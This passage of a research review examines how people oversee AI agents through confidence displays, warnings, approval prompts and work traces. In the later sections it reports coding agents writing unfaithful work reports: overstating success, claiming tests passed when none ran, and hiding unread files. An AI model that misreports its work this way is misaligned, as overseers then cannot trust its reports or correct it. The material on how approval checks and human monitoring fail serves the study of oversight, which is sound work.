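Expressions of doubt helped further when the researchers put them only on wrong moves. No real display could do this, because it requires knowing the right answer. In the more realistic version, the same words appeared whenever the model's uncertainty was above a fixed level. About 69% of these doubts were on wrong moves, but about 64% of all moves were wrong, so the doubts were little better than random at marking wrong moves. People who saw them were no better at telling right moves from wrong ones than people who saw the description alone. They also accepted fewer correct moves, though that difference could be due to chance.

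Poelitz and colleagues asked people to judge recordings, so the participants faced no consequences for accepting a bad move. The comparison between the two kinds of doubt is still convincing, because the wording was the same and only its placement differed.

Confidence figures from different systems can be especially hard to compare. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with 16 AI systems. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, then saw answers, confidence figures and explanations from two AI systems before making a final choice. One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine. One system wrongly answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

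The teams' first guesses were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. But when they relied on the confidence figures to revise an answer, they were right only 52.3% of the time. The last figure is rough, because the teams rarely did this and Gor and colleagues had to infer the reasons for each choice from video recordings. Still, it suggests that a screen showing several agents should put their confidence on a common scale, which means checking each agent's figures against its own results.

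### Probabilities and explanations

A screen can also explain an AI system's answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of seeing the answer from the effect of seeing the explanation. They gave 27 students visual puzzles, which were patterns with a missing piece. The students answered alone, then again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a short text or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI.

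| Stage | Correct answers | Students' confidence in their own answer, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made students more accurate but no more confident. Their confidence rose slightly when they saw the explanation, which did not measurably improve their accuracy, though a study of 27 people could easily miss a modest change. Still, an operator's increased confidence after reading an explanation is poor evidence that the explanation helped.

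The researchers then compared explanations with probabilities. They gave 100 other students similar puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six in ten. Students who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer got 60.5% right, the highest score of any group, but the groups with AI help did not differ significantly. A simple rule that accepted the AI's answer when its top choice was well ahead of the next one, and otherwise kept the student's answer, would have been right 69.5% of the time. Cohen and colleagues worked out this result afterwards from the students' answers, so it needs a fresh test, but it suggests that the students did not fully use the information in the probabilities.

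The results were different for verbal reasoning. In a third study, 80 students answered questions from the American law school admission test, and the AI was again right on six in ten. Students who saw the AI's probabilities got 47.0% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. Both groups would have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers. The AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the probabilities were little help in finding its mistakes.

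Written explanations from the AI raised the score to 72.5%. They also helped students correct 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 27.5% for students who saw only its answer. The researchers suggest that a verbal explanation is easier to check against a verbal problem than against a picture. But the studies also used different AI models, which may explain part of the difference in results.

### Confidence in an answer or in its parts

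If one step in an agent's plan is doubtful, a single confidence figure for the whole plan does not show which step it is. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detail helps. They gave 192 online volunteers eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI model's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. The volunteers could follow links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

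One group saw no display of uncertainty. Another saw a bar with a single number for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a number for each step, and a fourth saw individual words shaded red, darker where the model was less certain.

None of these displays significantly changed how often people were right, which ranged from 62% to 66%. With shaded words, however, people agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% with no uncertainty display. The diagram had no clear effect on agreement, but it reduced checking. People who saw it opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% with no uncertainty display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. The single figure did not significantly change agreement or checking, though it made people somewhat less confident in their own answers.

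Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. But its figures came from the same model as the answer, so studying the diagram did not provide an independent check. Similarly, if a screen showed a confidence figure for each step of an agent's plan, operators might study the figures instead of opening the database. Anyone testing such a screen should record how often operators check the underlying facts, as well as how often they approve.

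The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because each display also drew uncertainty differently. For the shaded words, the uncertainty was calculated differently too.

### Displaying a deliberately altered probability

Calibrating a confidence figure makes it more accurate. Some researchers have also altered figures that were already calibrated, because people seemed to make better decisions with the altered ones.

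Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, first tested the effect of calibration alone. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they would be to approve a loan, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Everyone judged 20 cases and learned the outcome of each. Calibration reduced the average error of the rain forecasts from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points, and of the loan forecasts from 6.4 to 0.6, but made almost no difference to how closely people's ratings followed the forecasts.

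The researchers then adjusted the calibrated figures using prospect theory, an account of risky choices by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. According to this theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A common formula for the weight that people give to a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ measures how strong the distortion is. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, an estimate for Americans from an earlier survey, and reversed the formula. If people respond to 90% as though it were 80%, the screen shows 90% when the true chance is 80%.

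With this adjustment, people's choices followed the forecasts more closely than with calibration alone in both experiments, but their trust ratings did not change. A closer match does not mean better decisions, because someone who cancels far too many picnics can still match the forecasts closely if they cancel more often when rain is more likely. The adjustment also spreads the displayed figures further apart, which may have made them easier to follow.

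Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) provide stronger evidence in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* because they measured how often people were right. Online volunteers answered questions such as which period a painting came from, then saw advice with a confidence level and could revise their answer. The advice was right more often than the volunteers were, but the volunteers changed their response only about half the time. The researchers therefore displayed a higher confidence level than the advice actually had, without changing which answer it favoured. In a test with British volunteers, this raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for recognising cities from photographs.

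They describe the change as a nudge for people who see "70%" and don't fully grasp what it implies. The nudge worked because the advice was good and people used it too little. Exaggerating the confidence of already overconfident agents, like those Kaddour and colleagues tested, would encourage operators to accept more failures.

The main objection is that an altered figure is false. Suppose a deletion has a 5% risk of destroying needed records. With the adjustment from prospect theory, the screen would show about 1.6%. An operator who reacts to 1.6% as though it were 5% would refuse the deletion, as intended. But an operator who compares the figure with their decision threshold of 2% would approve it. Given the earlier costs of 10,000 for a loss and 200 for stopping, approving has an expected cost of 500, compared with 200 for refusing. Software that applies the same threshold, or a colleague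 who reads the figure in a log, would make the same mistake.

The altered figure also works only if people keep responding to it in the same way. In the dot experiment, volunteers learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 rounds, so an exaggeration may soon lose its effect when feedback is quick. If feedback is slow, operators may never find out that the figures are wrong. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users and say that it is not yet suitable for practical use. They did not test experts or people who adapt to the AI over time. The dispute continues, and the title of *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) claims another benefit for inaccurate figures.

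For risk displays, the objection to altering the figure seems stronger than the case for it. A screen could show the true 5% beside the 2% threshold, which would also push the operator towards refusing. Neither experiment compared an altered figure with a true one shown beside the threshold.

Designers can also fit a figure to its user while keeping it accurate. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that in some situations, a perfectly rational person cannot always make the best decision from a calibrated confidence figure, because the figure may not fit with what the person already believes. Suppose a screen shows a calibrated risk of 4% for each of 100 deletions. The operator has a bad feeling about 50 of them, which carry a risk of 7.5%, while the other 50 carry a risk of 0.5%. An operator who relies on the screen and stops anything above 2% would stop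 all 100. If the software asked for the operator's own judgment first, it could show 7.5% for the deletions that seemed bad and 0.5% for the rest. Both figures would be accurate, and the 50 safer deletions could go ahead.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested this idea with 703 people who played an online card game with help from an AI. Adjusting the AI's confidence to account for the players' own confidence led to better decisions. But an operator would have to record a judgment before seeing each figure, and this extra work may be worthwhile only for actions that are hard to reverse.

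## Experiments on warnings and approval prompts

In the experiments on AI confidence, participants knew that their task was to judge the AI's answers. But an operator usually sees a warning or an approval prompt in the middle of other work, and may already have dismissed hundreds that looked the same. Researchers have tested how repetition and false alarms change people's responses, and recent studies have looked at approval prompts for AI agents.

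### Habituation

People quickly stop paying attention to repeated messages. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a brain-imaging study that found a dramatic drop in visual processing the second time people saw a warning.

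Neither result proves that people became less safe, because someone who knows what a message says has little reason to read it again. The danger is that they won't notice when the message changes. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested this in *Harder to Ignore?* by having people repeatedly dismiss the same dialog, then changing the text in one part of it. With more repetition, the share of people who responded to the change fell to about a third of what it had been. More people responded when they had to wait before dismissing the dialog. Repetition still weakened some of these designs, but not the two that forced people to interact with the text that changed.

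In the customer-database example, the prompt could ask the operator to type the number of records the agent will delete. An operator who typed 12 yesterday and 30 the day before would find it hard to overlook 40,000. Typing the number would also slow down harmless clean-ups, so it makes most sense for actions that are hard to reverse.

### Warnings that change their appearance

A warning might also keep people's attention if it looks different each time. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tested this in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. For three weeks, 102 American students installed and ranked three phone apps every weekday. Before each download, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as permission to delete their photos, and had checked with a quiz that they knew all four.

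Some students always saw the same design, while others saw one whose appearance changed at random, sometimes with an animation. Both groups started by rejecting 87% of the forbidden apps. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55% with the fixed design and 76% with the changing one.

Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the decline, because at the end the students still rated the forbidden permissions as far more worrying than the others. But nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so some may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter. This applied equally to both groups, so the 21-point gap between them is good evidence that the changing design helped. Students were also more likely to reject a forbidden app after at least a day without warnings, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

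A risk display's appearance can vary less, because some of its colours and symbols have fixed meanings. If amber means that two rules conflict, it must always mean that. A designer could vary a prompt's animation or background but should not change those colours and symbols.

The best design may also depend on the person. *Gradual Interventions*, a week-long study of 104 people by Meinhardt and colleagues, compared two ways of interrupting unwanted behaviour: an ordinary pop-up and signals that slowly grew stronger. The pop-up worked at first but soon lost its effect, while a gradual visual signal kept its good ratings longest. For highly impulsive people, however, the pop-up was the most effective.

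### Routine messages that resemble warnings

People can be habituated to a warning they have never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues asked 600 online volunteers to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, the volunteers had to dismiss a routine message about their score. A security warning replaced this message once, after either the first picture or the fifteenth.

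One of these warnings, a website's request for the user's location, looked very similar to the routine message. The odds that people would allow the request were 2.6 times as high after 14 routine messages, equivalent to a rise from about 25% of people to about 46%. Tiredness does not seem to be the reason, because volunteers who saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning took about as long to dismiss it after 14 messages as at the start.

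Click-through did not clearly increase for two warnings that looked quite different from the routine message. This fits the idea that similarity causes the problem, but few people clicked through those warnings even at the start (about 3% and 13%), so the experiment could have missed a modest change.

A hundred prompts from an AI agent about harmless file edits could therefore weaken an operator's response to the first prompt about deleting a database. Software designers usually try to make all dialogs look alike, which may make the effect worse.

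Timing also affects how people respond to messages. The Register (2016) reported on research in which about 90% of people dismissed messages that arrived at a distracting moment. The researchers advised showing messages at natural breaks, such as when someone has just finished a video. An agent's prompt usually appears when the agent reaches the action, whatever the operator is doing. Software could delay non-urgent requests until the operator finishes a task, but the agent would have to wait.

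### False alarms

Habituation can happen even if every warning is correct. False alarms give people another reason to stop responding, which is often called the "cry wolf" effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the many false alarms in safety-related workplaces to alarm thresholds set very low to minimize misses. False alarms are also numerous when harm is rare, as the base-rate calculation shows.

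A single false alarm may be enough to slow people's response to later warnings. *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* describes an experiment in which drivers received warnings that an emergency vehicle was approaching. Drivers whose first two warnings were true moved over more quickly at the third than drivers who had received a false one. There was no difference between drivers with one false alarm and drivers with two. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* points out that an earlier warning gives drivers more time to prepare but is more likely to turn out false, because the threat may disappear. Projections of what an agent might do many steps ahead have the same problem.

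Other experiments have produced conflicting results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) found that people ignored warning sounds about road hazards whether the sounds were fairly reliable or not. The paper cites some simulator studies in which people complied less as reliability fell and others in which false alarms made little difference. In one, false alarms helped, because people who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. These results therefore can't replace the invented obedience curve in Roulston and Smith's model.

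Graded alarms could limit the damage if people learn to ignore the unreliable level and still respond to the reliable one. The chemical-plant experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues partly supports this. Graded alarms reduced unnecessary repairs without a clear change in missed faults, but faults were common in that experiment, affecting three in ten containers.

Dangerous actions by an agent are likely to be much rarer. The first monitor in the earlier calculation flagged 90 dangerous actions and 4,995 harmless ones. If it showed the most suspicious actions in red and the rest in amber, it could show 143 in red, of which 30% were dangerous, and 4,942 in amber, of which 1% were. An operator could reasonably stop every red action and ignore the amber ones, but would then miss 47 of the 90 dangerous actions the monitor had flagged.

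Warnings may affect people most when the risk is neither clearly low nor clearly high. In *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior*, a 2026 study of mobile payments, warnings slowed people's responses most at medium risk. People may have slowed down because they were thinking harder, but this doesn't show that they made better decisions.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

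The largest test of approval prompts for an AI agent comes from Anthropic, the maker of the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026) announced that most individual and team users would no longer have to approve each action by default. In auto mode, an AI classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

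To compare this check with human review, the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers thought they were taking part in a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

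The testers blocked the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers added very little to the automatic check. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The testers caught only about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed.

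Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with habituation, but even early in the session they approved more than four in five. Some may have been used to such prompts from other work, and others may not have understood the command or may have been focused on the coding task. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the people who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

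Anthropic was justifying a change to its product, and the study's design may have made human review look worse than it is. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a destructive command could not have harmed anything they cared about. They also had to judge the text of a command, which is one of the less informative things a prompt can show. The result is strong evidence that this kind of prompt is a poor safeguard, but it isn't evidence of how well people would do with a preview of the damage.

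The comparison also leaves out harmless commands blocked by mistake, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands auto mode or the testers blocked in the study. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, reported at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, but that figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

### What people approve in real use

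Anthropic also published figures from real use, where people's own projects are at risk. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because if only one action in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect operator who cared only about danger would approve 99.9%. The difference between approval rates for prompts and plans does not directly measure attention either, since people often reject a plan because they want the work done differently. It does suggest that many users read plans closely enough to disagree with them.

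Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking. Some of these rules allow any Python program, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off altogether.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the manual approval sessions contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users may choose manual approval for different kinds of work and both figures cover only flagged sessions.

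Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This review could work better than the experiment suggests if an automatic check handled routine actions and the operator saw only a few important ones. Turan's simulation also suggests this. But the testers saw a stream of ordinary prompts, so their results don't show how well people review when requests are rare.

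### What an approval prompt shows

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examines the public documentation of 21 agent systems. Fifteen of them ask the user to approve actions while the agent is working, but they differ in how much they show. The table applies the main designs to deleting old customer records.

| What the prompt shows | What the operator would see | Where Wang and colleagues found it |
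|---|---|---|
| A bare question | "Allow this action?" | Default prompts in ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus |
| The raw command | The database command that deletes the records | Claude Code's default prompts |
| The command and a reason for the risk | The command, with a note that the deletion is permanent | Gemini CLI, when the agent asks for wider permissions |
| A preview of the change | The records that would disappear | File edits in Claude Code; code review in the agent Devin |
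| A plan | The steps for finding, checking and deleting old records | Devin, before it starts work |

A few products show a short summary that the user can expand for more detail. Wang and colleagues found that the most informative displays, previews and plans, appear with the kinds of approval users see least often. Most everyday prompts are for a single command and show only one line of text.

There are practical reasons for this. An agent usually makes one plan for a whole task but may run dozens of commands, and operators don't want to read a page of explanation for each. File edits are also easier to preview than commands, because the software already has the old and new versions of the file, while a command's effect may be unknown until it runs. But a database can count the records that match a deletion without deleting them, so a prompt to delete the customer records could at least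 show "40,000 records, 1,200 with invoices" beside the command.

Many prompts have an "Always Allow" button, which saves the operator from further questions but gives the agent a standing permission. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to email a financial report. In many products, "Always Allow" would let it send any file to anyone from then on. The paper's software, ConLeash, instead offers permissions limited to particular files and recipients, and prompts the operator again when the agent goes beyond them.

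The 16 participants in a study granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted tool-wide ones with an ordinary prompt. Fifteen preferred ConLeash, and all 16 trusted it more than letting an AI model decide. However, Anthropic's experiment suggests that an AI model can be far better than people at spotting a dangerous command. A limited permission is safer than a tool-wide one, but people who grant standing permissions more often could still allow a lot. The study is too small to show whether the new dialog prevents harm.

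### Warning labels and disclaimers

Some warnings describe an AI system in general rather than a particular action. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested such labels on a chatbot instructed to treat users' behaviour as reasonable and justified. In the preregistered experiment, 2,610 online volunteers discussed a conflict from their own lives with the chatbot.

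One group saw no label, and the others saw a banner that stayed above the conversation. The mildest version said only that the chatbot was AI, not human. The second warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The mildest label had no detectable effect. The two stronger ones made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective. But no label reliably changed how strongly people believed they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or repair the relationship.

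The contrast between opinion and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests, because the effects on opinion were small too. The strongest label lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by 0.09. Only the first result was statistically significant, but the two are similar in size. The evidence on people's willingness to repair the relationship is clearer, since the strongest label changed it by only 0.01 standard deviations. A banner saying "this agent can make mistakes" may similarly lower an operator's opinion of the agent without changing what they approve. The banner also looks the same for every action, like a screen that always shows the base rate.

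A label can't work if people don't see it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with an AI agent, such as choosing the best candidate for a job. Only 24% of those shown a fixed security notice at the start noticed it. One participant explained that they had been "more focused on solving problems". More people noticed a reminder that stayed on the screen, and an interactive alert was the most noticeable.

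## Experiments on interfaces for checking an agent's past and planned actions

An approval prompt covers a single action, but an operator often has to judge a whole task, either by checking whether the agent did a finished job properly or by working out where a plan will lead. Most of the experiments deal with finished work, so there is much better evidence about checking past actions than planned ones.

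### Finding errors in a finished task

Magentic-UI is software for supervising an agent that uses a web browser. It shows the operator a record of the agent's steps, called a trace, which includes the plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this trace and several alternatives in three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

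In the first study, people ran three tasks at once with the ordinary trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six cases, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer. In another task, the agent's log listed three items added to an online food order when the cart had gained only two, and the participant believed the log.

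The second study tried three shorter displays. People saw a finished task and had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Display | What it showed | Wrong answers recognised | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 9 of 23 | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | A short text with links to screenshots | 12 of 23 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | The requirements for a correct answer, and the assumptions the agent had made | 15 of 23 | 8.7 minutes |

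Each display came with its own tasks, so the results may differ partly because some errors were easier to spot. People's explanations are more informative than the ranking. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes it easy to see that an agent visited sensible websites in a sensible order, but not that it misread a price on one of them.

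In the third study, the researchers linked a list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant step. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this design and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. The effect size in the table is Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

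| Measure | Ordinary trace | New design | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Time taken over all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Judging from the averages, the new design did not help people find more errors, since they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either design. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the ordinary trace. People who missed an error were also more confident in their judgment with the new design.

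The coloured marks may be part of the reason. In the new design, the researchers manually put a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported as met, even when the report was wrong.

Samples of 12 are enough to show that a problem exists. If half of the people who receive an invented price fail to notice it, other operators will miss such errors too. But 12 people are too few to measure how much a display helps. Even if every answer counted as independent, the third study could not rule out a change of up to 28 percentage points, in either direction, in the share of errors found. The 95% interval for the time saved when people found an error includes zero. The interval for the increase in confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, or from almost no effect to a very large one, so that result needs a larger test before anyone relies on it.

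### Checking without finding the fault

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, looked more closely at how people check an agent's work by asking 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, a mistake that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants were told in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functions.

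People fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers traced how far people got with each defect.

| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
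| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes came from more general checks. Most failures happened after people had started checking. In 23 cases, they made only a generic check, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five, they misread evidence of the defect that was on the screen.

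People were usually confident even when they failed to fix the defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 such cases. Time spent was a better sign of whether they had missed it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

The participants also wore eye-tracking glasses. Across all cases, people who fixed a defect moved their eyes less often than people who did not. But 16 people fixed one silent defect and missed another, and when the researchers compared each person's fixed and missed cases, the differences disappeared or reversed. Eye tracking can show that an operator never looked at a warning, but these results give little reason to use it to test whether someone has checked properly.

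A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence at most. The share of silent defects that participants fixed also rose from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, after they had seen which of their earlier solutions were wrong. Practice may explain some of this improvement, but the result gives some support to planting known errors among an operator's requests and telling the operator which ones they missed.

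The overall success rate of 39% applies only to these defects. People fixed 8% of the defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest.

### Preventing a problem and correcting it

An operator can also follow an agent while it works. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four strategies for doing this with 48 people on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided work between person and agent, and in how closely the person was involved.

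The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how often people encountered problematic actions than on how well they corrected them. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they did not improve people's interventions as much once such an action was visible. Interventions also depended on whether people realised that a risky moment needed their judgment.

In the customer-database example, an operator who reviews the plan could change "permanently delete" to "move to an archive", and the dangerous command would never come up. An operator who watches the agent work has to spot that command among dozens of others. An experiment that only counts bad outcomes would not show whether a display helps people fix plans or catch dangerous commands, so it is worth recording both how often dangerous actions come up and how often people stop them.

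*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested websites with manipulative designs, such as defaults that favour the seller. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised an agent. But the usual split screen, which shows the agent's written plan on one side and its live actions on the other, forced them to divide their attention.

### Reports that agents write about their own work

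Operators often skip the trace and read the agent's final message instead. Unlike most displays, such as a fuel gauge, this message comes from the same system that did the work. If the agent wrongly concluded that a repair succeeded, its message will probably repeat the mistake.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with automatic logs of what coding agents did. Across 5,115 sessions with real developers, the reports mentioned 9.4% of the agents' actions. Some omission is reasonable, since a report that covered everything would be as long as the log. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. It is more worrying that reports were almost equally incomplete whether or not the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, with a difference of about 1.6 percentage points. An operator therefore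 cannot use an incomplete report as a sign of trouble.

In 2,327 sessions, the agent had also stated a plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. When an agent had followed its plan, its report matched the log well. The further it had departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead (a correlation of 0.55). These sequences are too coarse to show that a particular statement is false, but comparing an individual report with the log itself can show this. In one session, the agent reported that all tests passed, but the log contained no test run, only searches through the test files.

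Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked agents' reports against the agents' own records. Of 435 reports, 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. In a separate set of claims that agents had retracted after users challenged them, the most common fault was overstated success. One agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every command it was supposed to run. Both papers drew on the same public collection of coding sessions, so they do not independently confirm each other.

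*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on set tasks and found that they left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files.

More capable agents do not necessarily report their failures more often. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents on the same 361 computer tasks. The weaker agent solved 113 and declared failure 142 times. The stronger one solved 290 and never declared failure, although about 19% of its claims of success were wrong. An operator who relied on the first agent's failure reports would get none from the second.

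*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) tested how much of a task's state could be recovered from different sources. Answers based on the agents' routine reports were right 52% of the time, compared with 93% for answers based on the full record. Asking the agents specific questions also revealed far more than their routine reports did, but those answers still come from the agents.

Another option is to have a second AI model check the report against the log, but this checker also needs testing. The model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used accepted 66 of 99 claims, while a person who read the same logs accepted 36, so they drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. Yang and colleagues had more success with a checker that looked for specific kinds of false claim. It scored 93% on a measure that combines precision and recall, about 13 points higher than the same model when simply asked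 to find unfaithful claims.

### Approval screens built from recorded effects

A record that the agent cannot write to is a better source for the screen. Separate software logs what each command did and where the contents of each file came from. When the agent asks for approval, the screen shows the action's effect according to that log, beside the user's original instruction.

Checking an agent's past actions along with its planned one matters most when no single step looks wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name are both fine, so an ordinary approval prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

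The researchers tested four approval screens with 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instruction.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
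| The user's instruction and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts at all. Arranging the facts around the effect may have helped further, but the adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points had a 95% interval ranging from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The arrangement made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved seven of 30 requests with either screen.

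Real operators would see far fewer harmful requests. If they behaved as these volunteers did and one request in 1,000 was harmful, then per 1,000 requests they would stop about 0.3 more harmful actions with the last screen than with the first, but also about 58 more harmless ones. With the earlier costs of 200 for stopping an action and 10,000 for a loss, using the last screen instead of the first would be worthwhile only if more than about one request in 260 was harmful. This estimate is rough because it is based on only seven extra refusals of harmless requests. It suggests using such a screen for actions that an automatic check has already flagged, where harm is more common.

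The study also assumed that the statements of effect were correct. A log with gaps could lead to a clear, convincing statement that is wrong, and Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether people would notice.

### Simulating the future before approval

Recorded effects show the operator what the agent has done and what its next command involves, but seeing further ahead requires prediction. In *From Control to Foresight*, He and Lim (2026) propose that an agent should show its user several simulated futures before either of them commits to an action. In their example, an agent plans to book a cheap flight with a one-hour connection. The user might agree if asked only to approve the booking. A simulation could show a 30% risk from delays alongside a later flight that avoids the risk for $50 more. It might also show a flight to another airport that the user had not considered.

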